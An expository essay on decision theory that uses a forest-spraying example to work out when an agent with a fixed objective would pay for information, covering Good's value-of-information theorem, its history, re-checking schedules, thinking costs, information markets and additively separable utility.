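# When an Agent with a Fixed Objective Would Pay for News About It

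## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. One of its standard concepts, the value of information, measures how much better an agent can expect to do, by its own standards, if it learns something before choosing. The agent can be a person or a piece of software, as long as it has aims and is uncertain about some fact relevant to them.

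Suppose an agent cares only about how many trees will be standing in a certain forest at the end of the year, and a news service offers to report on the forest for a fee. People usually want to hear about the things they care about, and we would doubt that someone loved a forest if they had no interest in news of it. But this agent's objective counts only trees, and learning how many there are does not add one. The agent therefore has a reason to buy the report only if the report would change something that affects the number of trees. We examine below whether it has such a reason and how many trees the report is worth.

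### Beliefs, aims and signals

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz divides a decision problem into acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the agent's options. A state is the external circumstance that determines which act would lead to which outcome, and an outcome specifies everything the agent cares about. In his opening example, rising water threatens ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuer doesn't know which shaft they are in and has only enough sandbags to block one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. Blocking neither is therefore the best choice given what the rescuer knows, even though the rescuer would regret it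 wherever the miners turned out to be.

The probabilities in such a calculation are degrees of belief, or credences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Schwarz distinguishes them from frequencies and physical chances. For example, two agents can assign different probabilities to disease in the same forest because they know different things about it. Utilities are numbers that measure how much the agent wants each outcome. They need not measure pleasure or welfare, so an agent without feelings can have a utility function.

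Expected utility combines the two. For an act A and states S1, S2 and so on, it is

EU(A) = P(S1) × U(A in S1) + P(S2) × U(A in S2) + …

where P is the agent's probability for a state and U the utility of what the act would bring about in it. Take someone who is 80% sure that a wild mushroom is edible, and who gives a good meal a utility of +1, hunger −1 and death −100. Eating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and going hungry has −1, so the mushroom stays on the ground even though it is probably harmless. "Expected" is a technical word here for a probability-weighted average. Nobody who eats the mushroom ends up with −19.2 of anything.

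Expected utility theory says that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to pursue whatever ends one has. Critics raise cases of infinite value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. The first two problems don't arise for an agent that wants only trees in a forest of finite size. To set aside the other two, we stipulate that the agent's probabilities are exact and that it has no separate preference for safety.

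A signal is an observation whose content depends, perhaps imperfectly, on the state of the world. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, defines it as a rule that assigns to each state a probability distribution over possible observations. In one of her examples, a drug is either good or bad, and a patient recovers with probability 3/4 if it is good and 1/4 if it is bad. Whether the patient recovers is then a signal of the drug's quality. A news report about the forest is also a signal, because its content depends on the forest's condition.

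An agent that learns from a signal in the standard way conditionalizes, which means it replaces each probability with its old probability conditional on what it has observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as setting the probabilities of the possibilities ruled out by the evidence to zero, then scaling up the rest until they sum to one. For example, someone who hears that a fair die landed on an even number lowers the probabilities of 1, 3 and 5 to zero and raises those of 2, 4 and 6 from 1/6 to 1/3.

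The same procedure works for imperfect signals if we list combinations of state and observation. A doctor who thinks Liang's drug is equally likely to be good or bad assigns 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 to "good drug, patient recovers" and 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 to "bad drug, patient recovers". Once the patient recovers, only those two combinations remain possible, and the first has three quarters of their total probability, so the doctor's credence that the drug is good rises to 3/4. If the patient had stayed ill, it would have fallen to 1/4.

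Before the treatment, the doctor thought these two results equally likely, and their average is 1/2, the doctor's original credence. Liang shows that for every signal, the expected credence after the news equals the credence before it. If an agent could predict which way the news would move its beliefs on average, it should have moved them already. So the agent in the forest can't expect that buying a report will make it more hopeful.

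### Three meanings of "fixed"

The title question concerns an agent with a fixed objective, and the word "fixed" can mean at least three different things.

An objective is fixed when learning facts does not change the agent's utility function, though it may still change the agent's preferences among acts. Schwarz distinguishes basic desires from those that derive from them with the help of beliefs. He gives the example of a person who wants a party invitation, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing that there will be free beer. The person's basic desires need not have changed. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a starker example. A man wants to save his sister from pneumonia and believes that she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it. If he came to believe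 that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, and he would love her no less. News can therefore help an agent with a fixed objective by changing its mind about what to do.

Establishing that a real system has such an objective is harder. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that we cannot objectively measure whether a system is directed at a goal, either by observing its behavior or by probing its internal states. The forest agent has its objective by assumption, so this dispute does not affect the example.

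A quantity, as opposed to an objective, can be called "fixed" if no choice open to the agent would influence it, but "untouchable" is a clearer word for this. The trees in a forest on another continent are untouchable for an agent that cannot reach them, and so are the trees that stood in its own forest a century ago. Whether a quantity is untouchable depends on the agent's powers, not on how stable its goals are. An agent could have a fixed objective about trees it can influence, such as trees that it waters every morning.

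People also call a quantity fixed when it does not vary over time, which is another sense of the word. The forest on the other continent is untouchable but not constant, since it grows and burns. A stack of logs in the agent's shed is constant as long as the agent leaves it alone, but it is not untouchable, because the agent can carry a log away. Constancy matters mainly for how long a report stays accurate. A count of the forest goes out of date, so the agent would need new ones, whereas one count of the logs is enough while they remain undisturbed.

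In a "fixed objective", only the standard by which the agent judges outcomes is fixed. The number the objective concerns may still depend on what the agent or anyone else does. Someone who confuses these meanings and assumes that nobody can affect the number will conclude that news about it is useless, so the puzzle will look easier than it is.

It also matters whether the objective concerns the world or the agent's own beliefs. Yudkowsky's essay disputes the claim that a mother who wants her son to be well really wants to *believe* that he is well. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck will hold no pleasant beliefs afterwards. She has to imagine her son alive in order to plan the rescue, but the goal of the plan is his survival. *The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) argues similarly that a robot which consults an internal model to gather stamps is trying to get stamps,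 not to raise a number in the model. The forest agent wants trees in this sense. An agent that wanted a high *estimate* of the number of trees would have different reasons to buy or avoid news.

### A forest that may be diseased

The forest has 100 trees, and the agent assigns a 30% probability to blight. Its only decision is whether to spray. Spraying harms some trees even in a healthy forest but protects most of them in a blighted one. The agent's utility is the number of trees that survive.

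| | Healthy (70%) | Blighted (30%) | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unsprayed | 100 | 40 | 82 |
| Spray | 90 | 80 | 87 |

The columns are "healthy" and "blighted" rather than "many trees survive" and "few trees survive" because states must not depend on acts. Schwarz illustrates the problem with breaking this rule through a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and labels the columns "will pass" and "won't pass". Not studying comes out ahead in both columns because it is more fun, but the table leaves out the effect of studying on whether the student passes. Similarly, while the agent is still deciding, the news service can report whether the forest has blight but not the final number of trees, because that number depends partly on the decision.

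Neither act is better in both states. The agent has to weigh them:

- Unsprayed: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 70 + 12 = 82
- Sprayed: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 63 + 24 = 87

So the agent sprays, and expects to end up with five more trees than if it did not. An agent that assumed the more likely state was the true one would not have sprayed, because the forest is probably healthy.

Let p be the probability of blight. The expected number of surviving trees is 100 − 60p without spraying and 90 − 10p with it. These are equal when 50p = 10, or p = 0.2, where the agent expects 88 survivors either way and is indifferent. It sprays only if p is higher. Spraying a healthy forest loses 10 trees and failing to spray a blighted one loses 40, so spraying saves more trees on average only when the odds of blight are above one to four. An agent that considered only the worst case would spray at any probability of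 blight, however small. At a 1% chance, it would expect 89.9 surviving trees instead of 99.4.

It matters that the agent's utility is the number of surviving trees itself, because two utility functions can rank outcomes in the same order and still favor different choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. With one set of utilities, taking it has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. With another set that ranks the outcomes in the same order, leaving it at home does, 4.4 to 4. In the forest, an agent whose utility was the square root of the number of surviving trees would rank the outcomes as ours does, but it would start spraying at a different blight probability, about 16%.

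Counting utility in trees also lets us measure the news service's fee in trees. A fee of two trees lowers every entry in the table by two, and spraying still beats not spraying, by 85 to 80. If the service charges money, the agent converts the price into the number of trees that the money could have bought or protected, since it has no other use for money.

The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after the signal, minus the expected utility of choosing without it. The forest agent expects 87 trees without a report, so a report has value only if the agent expects more than 87 trees with it. The agent must work out this value before it hears the report. *Thinking like an economist 6*, a short piece about a farmer considering a new way to manage land, stresses that a buyer deciding whether to pay can only anticipate how useful the information will be.

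News worth paying for is different from welcome news. In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz recalls that the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey treated the desirability of a proposition as its "news value", roughly how glad the agent would be to learn that it is true. Suppose the agent has already sprayed. Learning that the forest is healthy would raise its forecast from 87 trees to 90, and learning that it is blighted would lower the forecast to 80. The forecast has a 70% chance of rising by three trees and a 30% chance of falling by seven. Weighted by those chances, the rise and the fall are both 2.1 trees, so they cancel. The prospect of good news therefore gives the agent no reason to pay for a report.

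News can have positive, zero or negative value. It can have negative value even though an agent could apparently just ignore it. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good says that free information before a choice never lowers expected utility under standard assumptions, but those assumptions don't cover every situation. In a game with several players, for example, everyone may react to a change in what one player can observe. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes how this can leave a player preferring a noisier signal to a clearer one.

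## How much news is worth, and when to check again

Suppose the news service offers the forest agent a perfect report on whether the forest has blight. The agent will leave the forest unsprayed and keep 100 trees if it is healthy, or spray and keep 80 if it is blighted. It puts the probability of blight at 30%, so with the report it expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94 trees. Without the report it sprays and expects 87. The report is therefore worth seven trees, and the agent should accept any lower fee and refuse any higher one.

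A quicker calculation gives the same number. The agent was going to spray anyway, so a report of blight would change nothing. A report of health, which has a 70% probability, would stop it from spraying and save the 10 trees that the spray would have killed. The news is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 trees. The same method works for the investor in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011), who can buy a bond that yields 1 for certain or a stock that yields 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 otherwise. Without information, the investor buys the bond, because the stock's expected yield is only 2/3. Good news about the stock would make the investor switch and gain 2, so perfect information is worth 2/3 × 2 = 4/3.

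### The formula and the proof

For a signal whose possible reports are r1, r2 and so on, the value of information is

[P(r1) × best EU after r1 + P(r2) × best EU after r2 + …] − best EU now

where "best EU" is the expected utility of whichever act has the highest one, given what the agent believes at that point. By Good's theorem, the result is never negative if the information is free.

The forest example shows why. The table below splits each act's expected survivors into the part from cases where the agent would receive a report of health and the part from cases where it would receive a report of blight.

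| | Report of health | Report of blight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unsprayed | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Spray | 63 | 24 | 87 |
| Best entry in the column | 70 | 24 | 94 |

An agent without the report has to choose one row for all the columns, while an agent with the report can choose the best entry in each column. Having the report can't make the agent do worse, because the agent could still choose the same row in every column.

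The general proof has the same structure:

1. For each act A and report r, let g(A, r) be the sum, over all states S, of P(S and r) × U(A in S). This is the entry in row A and column r. Each state comes with exactly one report, so adding up a row gives EU(A).
2. After report r, the agent conditionalizes. Its new probability for a state is P(S and r) / P(r), so the new expected utility of A is g(A, r) / P(r). The agent picks the act for which this is largest.
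3. Before the report arrives, the agent weights that result by P(r), the probability of receiving r. The two P(r)'s cancel, so column r contributes its largest entry. With the signal, the agent's expectation is the sum of the columns' maxima.
4. Without the signal, the agent picks the row with the largest total. Call that act B. In every column, the largest entry is at least as large as B's entry. Adding up the columns, the sum of the maxima is at least B's total, which is the maximum of the sums.

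*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, compares this to tax policy. Suppose a government wants to maximize total net income and has a menu of tax regimes. If it can choose a different regime for each US state, it can give each one the regime that maximizes that state's net income. The total is then at least as high as under any uniform regime, because no state's income is lower than it would be under that regime.

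The theorem also follows from the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, by which if you would prefer one option to another on learning that some proposition is true, and also on learning that it is false, you should prefer it now. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) applies this principle to the choice of whether to learn. Whatever you learn, you will afterwards think the act you then choose at least as good as the one you would have chosen in ignorance. Since you would be glad of the information either way, you should want it beforehand.

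### When the news is worth nothing

The gain is zero if the same act is best, or tied for best, after every possible report. Otherwise the gain is positive. A report can therefore be informative and still be worthless. Suppose a survey would move the forest agent's probability of blight from 30% to either 25% or 35%. Spraying is better whenever the probability is above 20%, so the agent would spray in both cases and shouldn't give up any trees for the survey.

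Pettigrew correctly states that the gain is positive if the agent gives some probability to evidence after which its original choice would no longer be among the best. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the gain as positive unless the set of best acts is identical after every result, which is slightly too generous when acts can tie. Suppose a survey would move the probability of blight to 20% or 40%, each with a chance of one half. At 20% the agent is indifferent between spraying and not spraying, and at 40% only spraying is best, so the sets differ. But the agent expects 88 trees in the first case and 86 in the second, which average to the 87 it already expected, so the gain is zero.

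The theorem is about expected utility, so true information can still leave an agent worse off in a particular case. In an example of Pettigrew's, the weather is sunny, windy or rainy with equal probability. Staying indoors has a utility of 8 in any weather, and going out has 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so you stay in. Now you learn that it isn't raining. Going out then averages 10, so you go, and if it is windy you end up with 6 instead of 8. But before you learned whether it was raining, you had a one in three chance each of gaining 6, losing 2 and seeing no change, so your expected gain from learning was 4/3.

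### Who proved it, and what the proof assumes

The theorem grew out of a puzzle about evidence. Why should we prefer to act on a probability calculated from many facts rather than one calculated from a few, if both calculations are correct? Torsell finds the question in a 1914 book by the philosopher C. D. Broad and in the *Treatise on Probability* (1921) by John Maynard Keynes, who called it "highly perplexing". Frank Ramsey, a younger colleague of Keynes at Cambridge, worked out an answer on two manuscript pages but died in 1930 without publishing it. A journal printed the note as Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who spent the academic year 1929/30 in Cambridge, published her own version in 1931, and Pettigrew credits her with the first in print.

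Savage proved the result independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The engineer Ronald Howard used the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966) to work out how much a construction company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid for a contract before making its own. I. J. Good published his three-page proof in 1967, in response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had raised Keynes's puzzle again ten years earlier. Philosophers mostly cite Good's proof, so the theorem has his name, although at least three people had found it before him.

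The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent maximizes expected utility, and its probabilities for the states do not depend on which act it chooses.
- The agent will conditionalize on the report and then choose the best act, and it is certain of this in advance. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that Good needs the certainty as well as the good behavior.
- What the agent learns is true, and exactly one of the things it might learn is true in each possible situation. With an unreliable source, what it learns is that the source issued a certain report, which is true even if the report is wrong.
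- The report is free. Ahmed and Salow count time and missed opportunities as costs, as well as money.
- Obtaining the report does not affect the state or the outcomes of the acts. Skyrms's illustration is a film comedy in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is.

The forest example satisfies all of these except that the service charges a fee. Since the fee lowers every outcome by the same amount, we can calculate the report's value as if it were free, then subtract the fee.

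### How the price depends on what the agent already believes

The value of seven trees depends on the 30% probability of blight. Let p again be that probability. Without a report, the agent expects 100 − 60p trees (unsprayed) or 90 − 10p (sprayed), whichever is higher. With a perfect report it expects 100(1 − p) + 80p, or 100 − 20p. Subtracting gives the price:

- If p is at most 0.2, the report is worth 40p trees.
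- If p is at least 0.2, it is worth 10(1 − p) trees.

| Probability of blight | Expected trees without report | Expected trees with report | Value of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 94 | 98 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 88 | 96 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 87 | 94 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 90 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 82 | 1 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

When the probability of blight is below 0.2, the agent plans to leave the forest alone, and the report can keep it from losing 40 trees by not spraying a blighted forest. Above 0.2, it plans to spray, which would lose 10 trees if the forest were healthy, and the report can prevent that mistake. The report is worth the most, eight trees, at exactly 0.2, where the agent is indifferent between spraying and not spraying.

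The report's value depends on how unsure the agent is about its decision, weighted by how much it would lose by a mistake. The value doesn't peak at 0.5 because an agent there, though least sure whether the forest has blight, has a fairly clear idea of what to do about it. An agent that is 90% sure of blight would pay at most one tree for the truth, and an agent that is 20% sure would pay eight, although both care about the forest equally. A low offer therefore doesn't show that an agent cares little about the subject of the news.

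If we plot the agent's expectation without a report against p, we get two straight lines that meet at p = 0.2. The expectation with a perfect report is a single straight line joining the two ends of this graph, and the vertical gap at the agent's current p is what the report is worth. Skyrms presents the theorem with such a diagram, and Ramsey drew one in his note. The same method works for weaker signals. If a survey would move the agent's probability either down to r or up to s, we draw a straight line between the points of the graph at r and s, and the gap at the current p is what the survey is worth. If r and s are on the same side of 0.2, this line runs along the graph, so the survey is worth nothing.

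The proof in this form requires only that the graph never curves downward, so that the average of two points on it is never below the graph. Any graph that follows the highest of several straight lines has this property, whatever the decision. Skyrms uses this property to extend the theorem to experiences that shift an agent's probabilities without making any statement certain, such as a glimpse of the leaves in poor light. He credits the extension to Paul Graves. The agent must trust the change, meaning that if it supposes its probability for a statement will end up at some number, its probability now, given that supposition, is the same number.

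The value of a report also depends on what the agent can do. Suppose it can also use a lighter spray that leaves 98 trees in a healthy forest and 68 in a blighted one. At a 30% probability of blight, the agent would use the lighter spray and expect 89 trees instead of 87. With a perfect report it would still expect 94, since the lighter spray is never the best choice once the state is known. The report is now worth five trees instead of seven, because the agent has a decent compromise to use without it.

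Suppose that instead of the lighter spray the agent has a drastic treatment that leaves 90 trees in a blighted forest but only 50 in a healthy one. Without a report, it wouldn't use this treatment unless it were at least 80% sure of blight. If the chance of blight is 30%, the agent expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 97 trees with a perfect report, so the report is worth ten trees.

Whitmeyer (2023), in *Making Information More Valuable*, gives the general condition. A new option never lowers the value of any information, whatever the agent's starting beliefs, if it is sometimes the best choice and takes over from only one of the old options. The drastic treatment meets this condition because it replaces only the ordinary spray, at high probabilities of blight. The lighter spray does not, because it replaces each of the old acts at some probabilities. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor can put an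 injured hand in a cast or do nothing. Adding surgery, which is best only if the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, makes information about the injury at least as valuable as before. Adding gentle exercises can make a small amount of information worthless, because the doctor would prescribe them whatever the information showed.

### When to check again

A report on the forest goes out of date. Suppose a perfect check has just found the forest healthy, and each week a healthy forest has a 5% probability of catching blight, which never clears up by itself. After n weeks without news, the agent's probability that the forest has blight is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Each week the agent decides whether to spray, and before deciding it can give up six trees for another perfect check.

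To keep the weeks comparable, assume that a spray works for one week and that replanting restores the forest to 100 trees without removing the blight. The agent's utility is now the number of surviving trees summed over the weeks, and the agent sees the forest only through the checks.

A simple rule is to buy a check if it is worth more than six trees for this week's decision alone. By the price formulas, this holds when 40p and 10(1 − p) are both more than 6, which means p is between 0.15 and 0.4.

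| Weeks since last check | Probability of blight | Value of a check this week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 5.7 |
| 4 | 18.5% | 7.4 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 7.7 |
| 9 | 37.0% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 5.99 |

The agent first buys a check in week 4. If the forest is still healthy, the probability of blight drops back to zero and the agent waits another four weeks. If the forest has blight, the agent sprays every week from then on and never buys another check. The agent also stops buying if it has gone too long without news. If the service closed after the first check and reopened in week 10, the agent would consider blight so likely that it would keep spraying. That probability could only rise, so under this rule the agent would never check again.

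The rule is shortsighted, because a check that finds the forest healthy also helps with the decisions of the following weeks. To see how much this matters, we can count the trees the agent loses before it discovers the blight, beyond what an agent that always knows the forest's condition would lose. It loses 40p trees on average in a week when it neither checks nor sprays, and six trees each time it checks. If it checks every four weeks, it loses 2.0 + 3.9 + 5.7 + 6 = 17.6 trees per round and goes through 5.4 rounds on average before it finds blight, so it loses about 95 trees in total. The total is 120 trees if it checks every week, 82 if it checks every second week, and 83 if it checks every third week.

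An agent that looks far enough ahead would therefore check every second week, when a check is worth only 3.9 trees for the immediate decision. It would also keep checking after the probability of blight passes 40%. If it expects many more weeks of decisions, a check is worth its fee until that probability reaches about 95%, because finding the forest healthy would save it many unnecessary sprays. The one-step rule is correct only if no later decision depends on the check's result.

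If the forest's condition could not change, one perfect check would be enough. It would set p permanently to 0 or 1, where further information would be worth nothing. The agent could also use the result in every later decision, so with a 30% probability of blight and ten weekly decisions ahead, a single check would be worth 70 trees instead of seven. The agent might need to repeat an imperfect check, but only to correct errors in the reading.

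Economists have studied the same problem for people who own shares. *Optimal Inattention to the Stock Market* (Panageas, Abel and Eberly, 2007) models a consumer who can find out what a portfolio is worth only by paying a cost proportional to its value. The best plan is to check at equally spaced times and live off a riskless account in between.

*Optimal Inattention to the Stock Market with Information Costs and Transactions Costs* (2013), by Abel, Eberly and Panageas, adds a cost of moving money between accounts to their earlier model. At first, the time until the next check can depend on how the consumer's wealth is divided between the accounts. If the fixed part of the transfer cost is small enough, though, the consumer eventually checks at constant intervals. In a working-paper version, they note that these intervals can be substantial even if checking costs very little. Consumers in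 these models go most of the time without checking their wealth, even though they always care about it.

### The cost of thinking

So far we have treated the agent's calculations as effortless, but in practice, reading a report and working out what to do about it both take effort. Halpern and Pass model this by having the decision maker choose an algorithm instead of an act. Utility then depends on both the result and the algorithm's complexity, which can stand for its running time, its memory use or the difficulty of finding it. For example, someone might offer you $1,000 for correctly saying whether a given number is prime, charge you $1,000 for a wrong answer, and pay you $1 if you pass. An agent with unlimited computing power would always answer, because the answer follows from the number, but most people would pass unless the number was small.

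When thinking uses up time or other resources, information can be valuable even if the agent learns nothing new from it about what it wants to know. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth $1,000,000. The lock has a combination of 40 binary digits, and you have time to try about a million (2²⁰) combinations. How much should you pay for the first 20 digits?

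The digits don't change the probability of any secret number, so an ordinary calculation based only on your beliefs about the secret gives them a value of zero. But there are 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, and without the digits your attempts have about one chance in a million of opening the safe, which makes them worth about 95 cents. With the first 20 digits, you can try every remaining combination and are certain to succeed. Halpern and Pass treat the agent as also uncertain about the outcomes of the available algorithms, and the standard formula then gives the digits their proper value of nearly a million dollars.

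An agent can also ignore news that is free to obtain because thinking about it takes effort. Halpern and Pass describe an agent that guesses whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1 after reading a series of signals, each of which is right more than half the time. If reading a signal reduces the agent's utility even slightly, the agent eventually ignores the remaining signals, because one more would improve its guess too little to make up for that loss.

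Halpern and Pass use this to explain why people give too much weight to early evidence. Two people with slightly different starting beliefs can read the same series and come to opposite conclusions, because one becomes confident and stops before the evidence starts to point the other way. They show that the effort of thinking *could* produce these patterns, but not that it is the cause in people.

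On the forest agent's price curve, a perfect report is never worth more than eight trees for a single decision, and no other report about blight can be worth more than a perfect one. The agent can therefore reject any fee above eight trees without first working out how likely blight is.

### Judging information before seeing it

The forest agent could calculate how much its report was worth because it knew which two reports were possible and how likely each was. Buyers often know much less. Someone who pays for an investigator's file may have no idea what kind of facts are in it. Buyers can inspect most goods first, but a buyer who has read the file no longer needs to buy it. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox, which Kenneth Arrow described in an essay on invention.

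*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) distinguishes the value of information before the buyer sees it from its value afterwards. In the forest, a report of health is worth ten trees once the agent has read it and a report of blight is worth nothing, which averages out to the seven trees the agent would pay in advance. A service that charged by the value after reading would earn ten trees for reporting health and nothing for correctly warning of blight. If it had to pay for its own investigations, it would prefer forests that were probably healthy.

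An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, tries to get around the paradox by having a language model read what sellers offer and decide what to buy on the buyer's behalf. The buyer receives only what the model has paid for, so sellers can allow inspection without giving their goods away.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that has read one item may still lack the context to judge it. In their example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% probability. A seller has a claim that would raise this to 40%, and a further fact that would then lower it to 20%. The claim moves the buyer's forecast further without that fact and so looks more valuable, which means a seller paid according to apparent value will leave the fact out.

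Their solution is to let the model consult the market again before it buys. It can ask for information about the items on offer, then for information about that information, and so on to a fixed depth. Whatever it buys along the way must remain available for the final decision. In their example, a person is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. The first round of offers includes the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. The second round, meant to help judge the first, includes the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer keeps this last fact, the best choice is boiled legumes, but if the buyer uses it only to evaluate the first round and then loses it, the best available choice is rice.

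Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what the sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other in which each decision uses only information bought to help with it. The proof resembles Good's: at each level, the buyer picks the best option given what it knows there, so it can't expect to do better under a different rule. The proof assumes that the buyer and the model reason perfectly from shared starting probabilities. The procedure also doesn't guarantee the best purchase in hindsight, which would always be to take the right final action without buying the information that led to it. The evidence so far is this theorem and a working server, with no trial that measures whether real buyers make better decisions.

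## News about a quantity the agent cannot change

Suppose the agent's sprayer breaks. The forest still has 100 trees and a 30% chance of blight, and the agent still wants as many trees as possible to survive, but it can no longer affect how many do. It expects 82 survivors, and a perfect report would change that forecast to 100 or 40. The report was worth seven trees when the agent could spray, but it is worth nothing now because the agent has no decision for it to improve.

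The agent may still have other decisions to make. Suppose it can plant either three oaks or five birches behind its shed, and its objective counts those trees along with the forest. If the forest is healthy, the agent ends up with 103 trees by planting oaks or 105 by planting birches. If the forest has blight, it expects 43 or 45. Birches give it two more trees either way, so it plants birches regardless of what the report would have shown.

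In general, let a be the agent's act and q the quantity it cannot change, and suppose that

U(a, q) = f(a) + g(q).

Utility of this form is additively separable. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) defines the conditional value of x given y as u(x, y) − u(y), the amount x adds when y is already present. Utility is additively separable when this amount is the same for every y.

After a report r, the expected utility of an act a is f(a) plus the expectation of g(q) given r. The second term is the same for every act, so the best act is the one with the highest f, whatever the report. Averaged over the possible reports, the second term equals the agent's present expectation of g(q), so the agent expects the same utility with the report as without it.

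The size of g does not affect this calculation. Even if the forest had 100 million trees and blight would kill 60 million of them, the agent would not give up one birch for the report. If the agent is unsure how many birches will live, f(a) is the expected number, and the result still holds as long as the report is no evidence about the birches.

### How such news regains its value

A quantity the agent cannot change can be evidence about something it can change. Suppose the agent has its sprayer again but cannot reach a second forest on the far side of a mountain range. Each forest has a 30% chance of blight, and the same weather spreads it in both. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance that both forests have blight, a 10% chance that only its own does, a 10% chance that only the distant one does, and a 60% chance that neither does.

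News that the distant forest is healthy lowers the probability of blight at home to 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. Spraying increases the expected number of surviving trees only when that probability is above 20%, so the agent leaves its forest alone. News that the distant forest has blight raises the probability to two thirds, and the agent sprays, as it would have done without the news. With the news, the agent expects 89 trees at home to survive on average, instead of 87, so the news is worth two trees. It would be worth the same two trees if the agent did not care about the distant forest.

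A report on its own forest is worth seven. Poh and Horvitz (1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, prove a general rule that covers this comparison. If Y gives no further information about the agent's utility once X is known, and the agent's decision affects neither X nor Y, then perfect information about X is worth at least as much as perfect information about Y.

The quantity can also change how well an act works. In the earlier example, the agent paid for news about blight in its own forest, although it could not change whether blight had arrived. The news was useful because spraying protects trees from blight, gaining 40 trees in a blighted forest but losing 10 in a healthy one. Utility then has a term that depends on the act and the quantity together, so it cannot be split into f and g.

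Finally, the agent's utility may not be proportional to the total number of trees. This case is less obvious because the distant forest can then matter even if it neither affects anything nearby nor provides evidence about it.

### A distant forest and a local gamble

Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of the number of trees in the world. A distant forest has either no trees or 10,000, with equal probability. Locally, the agent can either have 40 trees for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of 100 trees or none. The gamble is independent of the distant forest.

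| | Distant forest empty | Distant forest has 10,000 trees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 trees for certain | 6.325 | 100.200 | 53.262 |
| Even chance of 100 or none | 5.000 | 100.249 | 52.625 |
| Best entry in the column | 6.325 | 100.249 | 53.287 |

Without news, the agent takes the 40 trees. If it learns that the distant forest is standing, it takes the gamble instead. The news is therefore worth 53.287 − 53.262, or about 0.025 units of utility.

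The square root rises steeply near zero and then flattens out. An agent with no other trees would lose a lot by ending up with none, so it takes the safe option. With 10,000 trees elsewhere, the curve is almost straight over the next hundred, so the agent takes the gamble, which has the higher average, 50 trees to 40. The agent switches to the gamble above 22.5 distant trees. If it knew there were at least 23, it would pay nothing to find out whether there were 23 or ten million, because it would gamble either way.

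The news also doesn't become more valuable as the distant forest gets larger. If that forest had either no trees or 100, the report would be worth 0.119 units, almost five times as much as if it had either none or 10,000. The agent would make the same switch in both cases and gain ten local trees on average, but each tree adds more to its utility when there are fewer trees.

The agent would give up only about 0.59 of a tree for the gain of 0.025 units, if it had to pay in trees and in advance. Poh and Horvitz define the value of perfect information as the most the agent would pay for it, and they point out that this generally differs from the gain in expected utility. The payment is much smaller than the five trees that the news adds to the expected number, which rises from 5,040 to 5,045. This is because the agent pays whether or not the distant forest turns out to be empty, and if it is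 empty, the agent has just 40 trees and the loss matters more.

An agent whose utility is the total number of trees would take the gamble in both cases, so news of the distant forest is worth nothing to it. The news can also be worthless to an agent that is cautious about risk. Suppose an agent's utility is −e^(−T/100), where T is the total number of trees. If the distant forest is empty, the certain 40 trees have a utility of −0.670 and the gamble has an expected utility of −0.684, so the agent chooses the certain 40. Ten thousand distant trees would multiply both numbers by the same positive factor, e^(−100), so the agent would still choose the certain 40. Additive separability is therefore sufficient to make the news worthless, but not necessary.

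Linear and exponential utility have what Poh and Horvitz call the delta property. If x is added to every outcome of a gamble, the smallest certain amount the agent would accept instead also rises by x. The square-root agent lacks this property. It would require at least 25 certain trees in place of the gamble if it had no others, and at least 49.9 if it already had 10,000.

### Whether distant events should matter

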